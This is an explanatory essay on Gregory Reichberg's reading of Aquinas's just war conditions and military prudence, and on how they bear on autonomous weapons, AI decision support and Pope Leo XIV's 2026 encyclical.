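# Gregory Reichberg on Thomas Aquinas, just war and military AI

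## Reichberg's work and Aquinas's account of war

Gregory M. Reichberg is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) who works on the ethics of war. Much of his scholarship concerns Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar whose few pages on war became a standard reference for the just war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how people may use force. Since 2020 Reichberg has also led research on artificial intelligence (AI) in combat. The two interests meet when someone who reasons about war as Aquinas did must decide whether an officer may use a weapon that picks its own targets, or software that recommends whom to attack. Aquinas described both what makes a war just and what makes a good commander, and Reichberg has drawn more on one account than the other in writing about machines.

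Reichberg, who holds a doctorate in philosophy from Emory University, came to just war theory late. During the Gulf War of 1991 he was teaching at the Catholic University of America in Washington, and his dean asked him to discuss the American-led intervention on the radio in the light of Aquinas. He told Five Books for Catholics in an interview that he had never looked into just war theory and found a way to avoid the task. In 1998 PRIO hired him for his background in medieval philosophy, to join a group studying humanitarian intervention, an idea whose roots scholars often trace to Aquinas. From 2009 to 2012 he directed the institute's centre in Cyprus, where, according to PRIO, he coordinated dialogue on a political settlement for the divided island. He has belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a Vatican body of scholars, since 2016. According to New York Encounter's *Gregory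 M. Reichberg*, he also advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations in Geneva, where states discuss common rules for autonomous weapons.

### War as a sin against peace

Aquinas discusses war in the *Summa theologiae*, his main work of theology, which he wrote as an introduction for beginners. The discussion is in question 40 of the second part of the second part (cited as II-II), where he examines the virtues and the vices opposed to each. Almost everything that later writers took from him on war comes from article 1 of that question, which is about two and a half pages long.

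Each article in the *Summa* poses a question, lists objections, cites an authority on the other side, gives Aquinas's answer and then replies to the objections. Here he asks whether it is always sinful to wage war. The objections, as translated by English Dominicans in New Advent's *Question 40. War*, are serious ones for a Christian. The first two are that Christ warned that those who take the sword will perish by it, and that he told his followers not to resist evil. The third is that war is contrary to peace, which is an act of virtue, and only sin is contrary to an act of virtue. The fourth is that practice for a lawful activity should itself be lawful, yet the Church denied burial to men who died in tournaments, which were practice for war.

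The form of the question follows from its place in the *Summa*. Aquinas discusses war in his treatise on charity, the love of God and neighbour. Peace is one of the fruits of charity, and after discussing it he turns to the sins that destroy it: discord in the heart, contention in speech, and outward acts such as schism, brawling and war. Because war enters the *Summa* as a sin, Aquinas then has to address an older idea, known to him from Cicero and Augustine, that some wars are just. On Reichberg's reading, the famous conditions for just war identify unjust war and show how grave a sin it is. In *The Doctrinal Status of Just War in the Contemporary Teaching of the Catholic Magisterium*, Reichberg (2024) notes that for Aquinas the word "war" means a sinful violation of peace. Aquinas inherited the term "just war" and did not mean by it that justice prevails on a battlefield.

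Scholars dispute how much follows from this placement. The ethicist Richard Miller took it as evidence of a bias toward nonviolence. Reichberg offers a more modest explanation, that punishment would have dominated the discussion if Aquinas had put war under justice, and that putting it under charity let him keep a balance. But Reichberg adds that, within question 40, Aquinas never presents just war as an act of charity. Davis, in a review of Reichberg's book *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace*, thinks this concedes too much to Miller. He points to other passages of the *Summa*, including one where Aquinas praises military orders, whose members fight to protect their neighbours.

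Question 40 offers some support for Davis's reading. In article 2, on whether clergy may fight, Aquinas remarks in passing that it is meritorious to wage a just war, and merit in his theology depends on charity. In article 1 he also allows that a man must sometimes fight for the good of the very people he is fighting. So Reichberg seems right about what Aquinas says explicitly, and Davis seems right that Aquinas comes close to stating the thought. They agree on the larger point that a reader who separates the conditions from the treatise on charity loses Aquinas's reason for stating them.

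### The three conditions

Aquinas answers that a war is just when it has legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention, and that it needs all three. He notes that a wicked intention makes a war unlawful even when a rightful ruler declares it for a good cause.

Legitimate authority means that only someone responsible for a political community may begin a war. Aquinas argues that a private person who has been wronged can seek redress "in the tribunal of a superior", in the wording of the modern translation *Question 40. War*, and has no business calling up the people, as war requires. Rulers, however, have the care of a city, kingdom or province. They use the sword against criminals at home, and Aquinas reasons that their duty to protect the community extends to protecting it against enemies abroad.

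This condition excludes private feuds and wars that armed bands start on their own. It also explains how a soldier can kill without guilt. To "take the sword", in the sense Christ condemned, is to shed blood without the command or permission of a lawful superior. A soldier who fights under a ruler's authority uses a sword that someone else has entrusted to him.

Aquinas argues briefly that private people may not make war partly because they can take their disputes to a court. This distinguishes them from rulers only if rulers have no court above them. If a working court did stand above rulers, the same reasoning would seem to restrain them too. Aquinas does not draw that conclusion himself, but it matters for anyone who applies his argument to a world with international institutions. Reichberg has given the condition of legitimate authority more attention than it usually gets, devoting a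 whole journal article to it, *Legitimate Authority* (2012).

Just cause means that those whom a ruler attacks must deserve it "on account of some fault". Aquinas takes his examples from Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote some eight centuries earlier and is his main authority on war. A state may be at fault because it refuses to make amends for its subjects' wrongs or to return what it seized unjustly. Wars for plunder, territory or glory lack just cause. An attack on a neighbour that has done no wrong yet seems to lack it too, which makes preventive war a hard case for Aquinas's readers. But the condition is looser than modern rules in that it lets a ruler go to war to punish or to recover something, as well as to repel an attack.

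The fault Aquinas had in mind can be read in two ways. On a penal reading, war punishes the guilty, and the ruler who wages it acts somewhat like a judge. On a liability reading, the wrongdoer owes reparation and war enforces that debt, much as a civil court awards damages. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, took the second view. He used "fault" so broadly that almost any fault could create a liability, which let him explain how one prince might use force against another over whom he had no jurisdiction.

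Reichberg holds that Aquinas's doctrine is ambiguous between these two conceptions. Davis replies that the ambiguity comes from reading later legal language into an author who never worried about choosing between them, and who thought in terms of virtue and giving each person his due. This objection has some force regarding vocabulary, but the definition Aquinas borrows from Augustine mentions both punishment and restitution in a single sentence, so the two ideas appeared together before lawyers separated them.

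Right intention requires that those who wage war aim at some good or at avoiding some evil. Following Augustine, Aquinas excludes cruelty, the thirst for vengeance, an implacable spirit and the lust for power. He answers the objection that war is contrary to peace by saying that people who fight justly aim at peace and oppose only an evil peace, one that leaves a wrong in place. On turning the other cheek, he says that a Christian must always be ready in mind not to resist, but that the common good sometimes requires him to act otherwise.

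In this passage, Aquinas credits Augustine with saying that true worshippers regard wars waged to secure peace as peaceful. The translators at New Advent could not find the words in Augustine and trace them to a text of canon law. That fits Reichberg's account, in his interview with Five Books for Catholics, of how the doctrine reached Aquinas. The twelfth-century canon lawyer Gratian collected and organised passages from Augustine, and Aquinas then distilled this complicated material into a few principles. Reichberg thinks the simplicity and depth of the result account for much of its influence.

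Aquinas's simple account in article 1 omits last resort, proportion between harm and good, and the protection of non-combatants, all of which later writers made standard. Elsewhere in question 40 he says a little about conduct, for instance that lying to an enemy or breaking a promise to him is always wrong, but hiding one's plans from him is allowed. He does not discuss any actual war. Reichberg credits that step to Francisco de Vitoria, the Spanish Dominican who asked in the 1530s whether the conquest of the Americas satisfied the principles of Augustine and Aquinas. Testing a new military technology against Aquinas's principles is the same kind of step, and it requires judgments that article 1 does not supply.

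### *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace*

Reichberg's main work on the subject is *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* (Cambridge University Press, published online in October 2016, with a print date of 2017). Reichberg argues that readers have relied too heavily on article 1. He complains that Aquinas's commentators did him a disservice by detaching the article from the surrounding discussion of peace, and he tries to restore that context. He also looks for Aquinas's views on force elsewhere, above all in the commentaries on Scripture. During his second period of teaching in Paris (1268 to 1272), Aquinas often returned to the problem of reconciling just war with what Gratian called the "precepts of patience", the sayings in the Sermon on the Mount about enduring wrongs.

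Reichberg wrote the chapters of the first part as a unit. They cover Aquinas's treatment of war among the questions on charity, the permissibility of war, the precepts of patience, military prudence (the practical wisdom of command) and courage in battle. The second part covers the still-disputed topics of authority, punishment, self-defence, preventive war and the moral equality of combatants (the view that the same rules bind soldiers on both sides, whatever the justice of their cause). A closing chapter traces Aquinas's doctrine in recent Catholic teaching. Several chapters discuss right intention, but none is devoted to it.

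Davis calls the first part the best account so far of why the virtues, and charity in particular, matter for understanding Aquinas on just war. He is less happy with the second part, most of which began as separate essays. He argues that Reichberg moves there from a reading centred on virtue to a legal model that suits Grotius better than Aquinas. This criticism is relevant to Reichberg's later work on AI, which draws on the virtues. Reichberg (2026) returns to Aquinas on war in *Aquinas's Contribution to the Ethics of War*, a chapter for a volume on Aquinas and natural law.

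### The writings on AI

From January 2020 to December 2023 Reichberg led PRIO's *Warring with Machines* project, which had a grant from the Research Council of Norway. It focused more on the people who serve alongside AI, at every level of command, than on the machines. Reichberg and his colleagues wanted to keep lines of human responsibility clear as machines took over functions that only people had performed, and to find out how soldiers could remain capable moral agents in those conditions. They planned guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, and hoped to influence both military education and how developers design their systems. Their framework was virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character and dispositions of the person who acts. The project's members included philosophers, teachers at American military academies and a researcher from the arms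 manufacturer Northrop Grumman.

The publications came out over the following years:

- Reichberg and Syse (2021), in *Applying AI on the Battlefield*, survey the moral arguments for and against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Henrik Syse is a colleague at PRIO.
- Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, add decision support, meaning AI that recommends targets to a human who decides, and discuss faults such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
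- Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, a PRIO Paper with Reichberg among its six authors, follow AI through intelligence gathering, command and the operation of weapons.
- In May 2026 Reichberg gave an interview to katolsk.no (2026) on war and AI in *Magnifica humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV.

Reichberg now leads a further project, on assessing the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons, with Jovana Davidovic.

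These writings draw more on prudence and virtue than on the three conditions. In their 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse use Aquinas's account of military prudence to argue that machines cannot replace human combatants. They bring up just cause briefly when discussing whether the side in the right may fight without risk to its own soldiers. In the abstract of their 2024 chapter, they present virtue ethics as the way to assess how designers, machines and users interact, and mention none of the conditions. The abstract of the PRIO Paper mentions neither the conditions nor prudence. The interview is the exception, since Reichberg talks there mainly about self-defence, last resort and non-combatants, but last resort and the protection of non-combatants are additions to Aquinas's list.

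A plausible reason for the choice, inferred here rather than given by Reichberg, is that authority and cause concern a ruler's decision to go to war. Most of the argument about military AI concerns decisions made during a war by commanders and soldiers who did not start it, and Aquinas's account of prudence is more relevant to those. Right intention might have connected the two kinds of decision, since it applies to everyone who wages the war, but in these writings Reichberg does not base an argument about machines on it.

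## Whether AI changes when force may be used

Aquinas held that a ruler could go to war to punish a wrong or to recover what another state had taken. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV appeared to reject the whole tradition that grew out of this view. Paragraph 192 of the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal teaching letter about artificial intelligence, calls just war theory "outdated", while reserving "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Reichberg thinks Leo meant something narrower than that no war can now be just. If Leo had ruled out all just wars, a Catholic who asks how AI bears on Aquinas's conditions would be asking about a doctrine the Church had abandoned.

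### What Leo called outdated

Reichberg discussed the sentence in an interview with katolsk.no six days after the encyclical came out. He begins with the word "war" and reads Leo as rejecting the "war of choice", in which a state that believes another has violated its rights goes to war to settle the dispute and restore justice. This view of war was common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when states had no international framework for resolving disputes.

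Popes and governments had already turned against it. In his Christmas radio message of 1944, Pius XII described war as "out of date" as a way of resolving international conflicts. The founders of the United Nations wrote the same conviction into its Charter the next year. In 1963 John XXIII argued that the destructive force of modern weapons had made war unfit to repair a violation of justice.

Reichberg then notes that the encyclical itself relies on standard criteria of just war theory. Leo appeals to last resort in paragraph 197 and insists in paragraph 199 that armed forces must not confuse combatants with non-combatants, so these criteria cannot be what he calls outdated. States now have a framework for settling disputes and should use it, but it sometimes fails, and a state may then need force to defend itself. Just war theorists study the criteria for using force in those cases.

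The full text of Pius's message (Vatican 1944) supports this reading. Pius calls for a ban on wars of aggression, then welcomes plans for an international body with supreme power to stop aggression before it grows. He foresees economic sanctions and "even armed intervention". He was therefore calling war out of date as a way to settle disputes at the same time as he hoped for an authority above states. Aquinas's argument about private disputes assumes that there is no court above rulers, and such a body would be that court.

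Reichberg says that Leo is not rejecting moral reflection on armed force as Aquinas practised it. But Aquinas's examples of a just cause are an unrepaired wrong and an unjust seizure, and a war over either looks much like the war John XXIII ruled out. If Reichberg is right about Leo, Aquinas's way of questioning a war still applies, but with a narrower just cause than Aquinas stated. Reichberg does not discuss this consequence in the interview.

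### The case for a real break

Some Catholics think Leo went much further. Zokovitch (2026), a former director of the peace group Pax Christi USA, reads him as denying that any war today can be just. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's office for human development, told reporters that "one cannot talk about just war", though he too accepted the right to self-defence, according to the news report *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war*.

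Leo's later remarks lend this reading some support. *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (Giangrave, 2026) reports that he told journalists on 6 June that the theory came from "centuries past", when people could not imagine today's weapons. He also made "overcoming" the theory a theme of a meeting of cardinals that month. Theologians in a Vatican study group, quoted by Religion News Service, had called older frameworks for legitimate defence, and even more so for just war, "increasingly inadequate". Their doubt is wider than Reichberg's reading allows for, because it extends to the justification of defence.

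On the same flight, however, Leo was asked about the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in February, and he answered that the criteria for a just war "are not present". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) quotes this answer from the New York Times. Leo would have had little reason to apply the criteria if he thought them obsolete. The essay treats paragraph 192 as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history, but still presents Leo as relying on the theory's principles in his warnings about technology.

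The Catholic philosopher Feser (2026) agrees with Reichberg, arguing that Leo keeps the principles but rejects any application of them that would permit war for purposes beyond strict defence. The moral theologian Winright (2026) also agrees with Reichberg, whom he cites in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, and adds proportionality to the list of criteria Leo uses. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, Winright allows that the theory may need updating.

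Feser quotes conservative churchmen to argue that Leo's position is not a liberal novelty. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani argued in 1949 that modern wars could never meet the conditions for a just war. Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, asked in 2003 whether the new weapons left any room for a just war. Both men went further than Feser's argument requires. Ottaviani would have allowed even a defensive war only with "certainty of success", a test that few defenders could pass.

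There are two arguments for calling war outdated. The first is that states now have institutions for settling disputes, which still permits self-defence whenever those institutions fail. The second is that modern weapons are too destructive, which puts even self-defence in doubt, because a defensive war can kill just as many civilians as an aggressive one. If AI led to weapons that reliably spared civilians, the second argument would be weaker, but states would have no new reason to bypass a court or a negotiation.

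Reichberg has the better case on the text. The disputed sentence preserves the right to self-defence, and in a footnote to it Leo quotes Pope Francis's complaint that people stretch this right to cover "preventive" attacks. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "war". Reichberg recalls an archbishop telling him that just war was a thing of the past. When Reichberg said that Ukraine was waging a just defensive war against Russia, the archbishop replied, "That's not war, that's defense."

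But the choice of words does not settle every case. Greydanus, in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, suggests that recent popes have in effect limited permissible lethal force to the defence of innocent life. Reichberg's main example of a good use for AI weapons depends on whether this includes defending innocent people in someone else's country, which is a question of substance.

### Whether AI makes war too easy

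In paragraph 183 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo grants that military AI can help to protect civilians, but warns that it can also "lower the threshold for the use of force" and shield people from responsibility. He goes further in paragraph 197. Drawing on a Vatican note of January 2025, he writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, and that this violates the principle of last resort.

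Reichberg and Syse set out an older form of the argument in their 2021 chapter and credit it to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A government loses support at home when its soldiers die, as the United States learned in Vietnam. A leader with a large force of autonomous weapons expects fewer such deaths, so starting a war more often looks like a workable policy, and wars become more frequent. Reichberg and Syse list this among the pessimists' arguments without endorsing it. They note that the pessimists also think the promise of bloodless war is false, since a country whose robots have lost would have to face the victor's robots with its own people.

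The argument is a prediction about how leaders will behave. A leader breaches the principle of last resort by attacking while other means might still work. Cheap weapons make that more tempting, though they do not themselves breach the principle. The prediction is plausible, but neither Leo nor the 2021 chapter offers evidence of how large the effect would be.

In his 2026 interview, Reichberg agreed that distance and less danger to a country's own personnel can lower the threshold for using force, but he disputed that the result must be bad. He thinks a lower threshold may be welcome where force ought to be used. His example is Rwanda, where he said "a million people were slaughtered" and no country would put its own personnel at risk to stop the killing. He called the threshold "simply too high" and asked what might have happened if states had been able to send autonomous weapons instead.

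This is a good reply to anyone who treats a high threshold for using force as a moral safeguard in itself. Fear of casualties restrains a government considering a rescue as well as one considering a conquest. But the example omits a good deal.

Risk to troops certainly mattered in Rwanda in 1994. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the UN Security Council cut the force already in the country. A government that could have sent machines instead of soldiers would still have needed the authority to send them. For Aquinas, a ruler's authority to wage war comes from the responsibility to care for a particular community, and no foreign ruler had that responsibility for the Rwandans.

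Statements by later popes, which Winright collects, offer some help here. John Paul II wrote in 2000 that when political efforts and non-violent defence fail to protect a population, it is legitimate "and even obligatory" to disarm the aggressor. Francis was more guarded. He said that it is licit to stop an unjust aggressor, but declined to say "bomb" or "make war" and worried that powerful nations use such rescues as a pretext for conquest. Together with Pius XII's hope for a common organ of peace, these statements favour a rescue that an international body has approved. Autonomous weapons might make such a body readier to act, but they would also make it easier for one powerful state to act without its approval.

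A machine would also have struggled to tell killers from victims in Rwanda. Soldiers and militias did much of the killing, but so did civilians, often with machetes and often against their neighbours. A man holding a machete might have been an attacker, a farmer or someone guarding his family. Reichberg and Syse observed in 2021 that identifying irregular fighters takes subtle judgments of context, and that the machines of the time mostly could not distinguish anger from fear. Reichberg now suggests that AI could identify non-combatants to protect them. Better perception would help, but the example is still much more convincing for limited tasks, such as guarding a church full of refugees or breaking up a militia roadblock, than for a hunt through villages.

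Reichberg also imagines these weapons only in the hands of the rescuers. In 2021 he and Syse reported the worry that others might steal and reprogram such systems, and that the least scrupulous countries would win an arms race. Leo similarly writes that people can quickly turn tools built for defence to attack, and he describes militias, jihadist groups and criminal networks that already fight outside any state's control. A genocidal government with autonomous weapons would need fewer willing killers, and it could use the same weapons to keep rescuers out. Rwanda is therefore a strong argument for giving an authorised rescue force better means, but a weak one for lowering the threshold for using force everywhere, because the threshold would also fall for the people committing the massacre.

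### Aquinas's conditions and a leader who relies on AI

Reichberg does not work out what legitimate authority, just cause and right intention would each require of a leader who relies on AI, so readers have to infer it.

Aquinas's requirement of authority is harder to meet when a system reacts before anyone in government knows of an attack. An air defence battery that shoots down a missile over its own city poses little problem, because the government has decided in advance that it should, much as a ruler entrusts the sword to a soldier, and the interception does not start a war. But a system that automatically struck the launch site in another country, or retaliated within milliseconds against a foreign computer network, might begin a war that no responsible person had decided to begin. Aquinas's condition would then require a leader to settle beforehand exactly which responses the system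 may make, and to keep for human decision any response that could amount to opening a war. A general order to "respond to threats" would hardly be enough, because the leader who gave it would not know which wars it might start.

Leo worries, in paragraph 198, that AI will turn defence into "threat prediction". This matters because Aquinas's just cause requires a fault in those attacked. Suppose that a system puts the chance of an attack by a neighbouring state within a year at 90 per cent. The neighbour has not yet done what is predicted, so a leader who could point only to the score could not name a fault. But the neighbour may already be doing something wrong, such as massing troops for an invasion, and AI may help analysts find the evidence. Those preparations could then be a just cause.

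Machines can also be wrong about attacks that seem to be happening now. Reichberg and Syse recount the case of a Soviet colonel whose computer reported an American missile launch, then several more, at its highest level of confidence. With seconds left, he called the operators of the ground-based radar, who had detected nothing. The system had mistaken light reflecting off clouds for missiles. The colonel checked the alarm against an independent source, and a leader who wants to satisfy Aquinas's condition needs the time and the means to do the same.

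Aquinas's requirement of right intention applies to the people who wage the war, so a machine's lack of vengefulness or lust for power does not satisfy it. A leader who wants to dominate a neighbour has the same bad intention even if the system used to do it is emotionless and accurate. The people who define the system's goal matter as well. If they tell it to maximise enemy losses while the leader speaks of restoring peace, the war may in practice follow the goal they wrote down. To meet the requirement, a leader would therefore have to know what the system is optimising and ask whether that serves the peace for which the war is supposedly being fought.

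### What reliance on AI does to the decision

These demands all assume that a leader can still exercise judgment. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that reliance on AI will erode that ability. He uses two other principles from the just war tradition. The first, which entered the tradition only in the sixteenth century, is that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. The second, a recent addition, is that a state should not launch a limited strike that is likely to escalate into open war. He chose them because they concern probabilities, where AI should be most able to improve moral decisions about war, if it can improve them at all.

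Renic acknowledges that an AI system that processed more data and felt no anger might make better decisions about going to war than human leaders do. Leaders often overestimate their chances of winning, and they have gone to war out of fear, revenge and frustration. Experts have also underestimated a country's chances, as when many predicted in February 2022 that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine.

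His first reply is technical. Biased data produces biased analysis, language models produce false information, and errors in opaque systems are hard to detect. Better engineering could weaken these objections. The harder problem is that there is no common scale of success for a system to learn from. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck also decide wars and are hard to measure.

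Renic's main concern is that leaders will stop asking what their violence is for. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics and body counts and misjudged their enemy's will to continue. Renic supposes that a decision-support system would have confirmed, before the 2011 intervention in Libya, that NATO was certain to win quickly. NATO did win, but Libya disintegrated. The useful question was what kind of peace would follow, which is close to what Aquinas asks under right intention.

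Neither war involved the AI that Renic fears. They show that officials can mistake measurement for judgment without AI, and his claim that AI will make the habit worse is an extrapolation. He argues more directly that AI may encourage escalation, because people tend to prefer acting to waiting and an interface that keeps presenting options for action may strengthen that tendency. Goalkeepers, for example, dive at penalties when they might do better to stand still. He also points to reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza. He concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and those personnel were choosing targets in a war that others had already begun.

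One of Renic's remedies is for governments to keep some deliberate inefficiency in the process, so that officials have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. This fits the Soviet colonel's case, where a pause prevented a catastrophe, but it fits Rwanda less well, because the killing went on while governments deliberated.

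## Whether a machine can have the prudence that war requires

Renic fears that leaders who rely on AI will stop judging for themselves. This would matter less if machines could judge in their place. In their 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse set out an argument that no machine can do so on a battlefield. The argument draws on Aristotle and on Aquinas's account of what a commander needs, and depends on whether a machine can have a will.

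### Command as a virtue

For Aquinas, prudence is practical wisdom, the virtue of judging well what to do here and now. In modern English the word means little more than caution, but a prudent commander in Aquinas's sense may decide to attack. In article 4 of question 50, Aquinas asks whether war calls for a special kind of prudence. New Advent's *Question 50. The subjective parts of prudence* gives three objections: that warfare is an art, which Aristotle distinguishes from prudence; that trade and crafts also belong to civic life but have no prudence of their own; and that success in war depends heavily on bravery, which belongs to the virtue of fortitude.

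Aquinas answers by comparing a community to an animal. An animal has desires that lead it to what is good for it and a power to resist attackers. A community likewise needs political prudence to arrange its common life and military prudence to repel its enemies. He grants that war is partly an art, since it has rules for using arms and horses. But command falls under prudence because soldiers protect the entire common good, whereas a merchant works for private profit. Fighting requires fortitude, and directing it requires prudence, above all in the commander-in-chief.

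The purpose matters because prudence differs from craft, as Aquinas explains in question 47, *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it unknowingly, because he evidently knows how to do the work properly. But someone who does wrong on purpose is less prudent than someone who does it unknowingly. A gunner who deliberately shells a hospital may be an excellent gunner, but he is a worse soldier than one who hits it after misreading a map. Aquinas allows that someone who reasons well about victory is prudent in matters of war, though not prudent without qualification, whereas a robber who plans well has only a false prudence.

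Reichberg (2010) concludes from this in *Thomas Aquinas on Military Prudence* that command is more than a morally neutral skill aimed only at victory. He calls prudence an inner compass for decisions amid the confusion of battle. Reed Bonadonna, a former Marine infantry officer, takes up the idea in *Military Command as Moral Prudence*, published in The Strategy Bridge. Students at the merchant marine academy where he taught sometimes told him that Hitler was a great leader. He answered first that Hitler had left Germany defeated and in ruins, and then that a proper definition of leadership excluded Hitler anyway. Only the second answer is close to Aquinas's view, since it would hold even if Hitler had won.

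For Aquinas, prudence has three acts: taking counsel, which means inquiring into what could be done; judging what the inquiry has found; and commanding, which means putting the conclusion into action. An officer who has to take a village asks which routes exist and who lives along them, decides which route is best, and gives the order. Command is the chief act, because prudence exists for the sake of action. In question 51, *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence*, Aquinas adds that good counsel, good judgment and good command have different causes and sometimes occur separately. On this account, software that compares routes might help with counsel, and perhaps with judgment, without having prudence.

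### The argument from will

Reichberg and Syse apply this account to autonomous weapons. Their argument has five steps:

1. Battle is so unpredictable that no set of rules and no body of knowledge can settle what a combatant ought to do here and now.
2. Judging rightly in such conditions takes a well-ordered will, which directs a person's attention to what matters morally.
3. An AI system has no will, however well it imitates human thinking.
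4. An AI system therefore cannot have prudence.
5. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot be a trustworthy substitute for a human combatant.

For Aquinas, the will is the rational desire that moves a person toward what he judges good. The intellect grasps general truths, such as that nobody should intentionally harm non-combatants. The will desires particular things, so it directs the intellect to the individual in view, as when a soldier thinks, "I do not want to harm this person." A soldier who cares about not killing children is more likely to notice the child in the doorway, so his concern makes up for some of what he cannot know.

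This is the first of four objections of principle to autonomous weapons that Reichberg and Syse present in the chapter. They appear to find it persuasive, since they state it in their own voice and do not answer it, whereas they follow the objections from human dignity and shared risk with replies. But the chapter surveys a debate, and its abstract does not list this objection among the counterarguments. Reichberg and Syse do not call for a ban, they mostly set legal questions aside, and in 2024 they again surveyed the arguments on both sides.

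### Rules and the confusion of battle

Soldiers have to deal with weather, terrain and damaged buildings, which are hard to predict, and also with opponents who have free will. Reichberg and Syse therefore reject the hope, which they trace to Socrates, that enough knowledge would guarantee right action. Engineers who program moral rules into a weapon face the same difficulty. When rules conflict, a robot that treats them all as absolute may do nothing, and one that treats them as guidelines may do something forbidden. The robot must also recognise which features of a situation are relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A robot with a rule to prevent harm to humans might mistake a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier for an attacker.

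The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a partial solution in 2009. In his design, software checks each attack against the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and blocks the weapon from firing if the attack breaks any of them or if compliance is in doubt. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) argues for regulating such weapons instead of banning them. A shorter version, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, applies Arkin's design to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The hospital's coordinates would have been in the software as a no-fire area, so the weapon would not have fired on its own. This assumes that someone had entered the right coordinates, but a machine can follow such a restriction without having a will.

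Howard concedes that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but he points out that the discernment a weapon needs depends on its task. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area. A robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions, perhaps between a frightened driver and a suicide bomber. The first premise is convincing for the checkpoint robot but much less so for the missile.

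Aquinas also gives a reason to be careful about moving from the first premise to the second. Navigation and medicine are uncertain too, and he says their practitioners must take counsel, but he still counts them as arts. A good navigator need not be a good man, so unpredictability alone does not show that a task requires a well-ordered will. War differs from navigation because it is supposed to serve the common good. A commander deciding how many soldiers to risk to spare a village has to weigh lives against each other, and he will probably weigh them badly if he does not care about the villagers.

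### The officer who doubted the warning

Reichberg and Syse use the Soviet colonel's false alarm to illustrate the frame problem, not to support the argument from will. The case is still a good test of that argument.

The colonel's conduct fits Aquinas's three acts of prudence. He suspected a bug and waited, then took counsel from the radar operators. He then had to judge which source to believe and act on that judgment. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's advice to take counsel slowly and act on it quickly, and the colonel took time for counsel even though he had only seconds left.

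It is harder to say which of his qualities mattered. A person who dreads nuclear war has a motive to look for another explanation, and a system that compares signals with a threshold has none, which fits the second premise. But a simple rule against treating any warning as an attack until an independent sensor confirmed it would have had the same result. The original fault was in the detection system, and engineers could correct that without giving the machine a will. We would also judge the colonel's reluctance to believe his screen very differently if the missiles had been real. The case is good evidence for keeping a person who can question a machine's report, but it does little to show that only a being with a will could have questioned it.

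### Fear, rage and mercy

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons rests largely on the failings of soldiers, who commit war crimes out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A robot feels none of these. It also has no need to defend itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. Reichberg and Syse add other advantages that supporters expect: a robot could take risks to protect civilians and carry enough weapons to choose one that disables an enemy instead of killing him.

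According to Howard, Arkin relies mainly on a study of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command. In it, soldiers admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and acknowledged that they did not know what counted as a war crime. Arkin therefore asks only that a robot do better than the average human soldier.

Critics reply that he has adopted the ancient Stoic view that emotion always leads people astray. Soldiers have spared enemies out of mercy when killing them would have achieved nothing, and some have refused wrongful orders. Feelings often alert people that a rule does not fit the case. Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, also see a use for fear. An emotionless weapon hacked to commit atrocities would have no pangs of conscience to restrain it.

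The study shows how ordinary soldiers fall short, and the stories of mercy show what some soldiers do at their best, but neither shows how often emotion prevents a wrong compared with how often it causes one. If fear is the problem, an army can sometimes remove the soldier from danger and still leave the decision to a human being. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort the judgment of drone pilots, who work far from the fighting. He thinks that seeing their targets closely through a camera may also make them more reluctant to kill.

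The dispute about emotion is separate from the dispute about the will. For Aquinas, fear and anger are passions, which humans share with animals, whereas the will is a rational desire. He thought angels had wills but no passions. So even if Arkin is right that a fighter without emotions would behave better, it does not follow that a fighter without a will would too.

### Virtue learned from examples

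Howard wants to add to Arkin's rules. He and others are working on neural networks that would learn habits of moral response, roughly as children do. Reichberg and Syse describe the same idea and thought in 2021 that it was still a long way off. Aquinas gives it some unexpected support. He says in *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself* that the particular cases a person might meet are infinite, but that experience reduces them to a limited number that usually occur, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. Machines are good at learning from large numbers of cases.

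Arkin objects that such a network could not reconstruct a justification for its choices, and that its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that the reasons they give are rationalisations after the fact. His reply is fair for a single soldier but works less well for an army, because soldiers differ in character, while copies of one trained system may all have the same blind spot.

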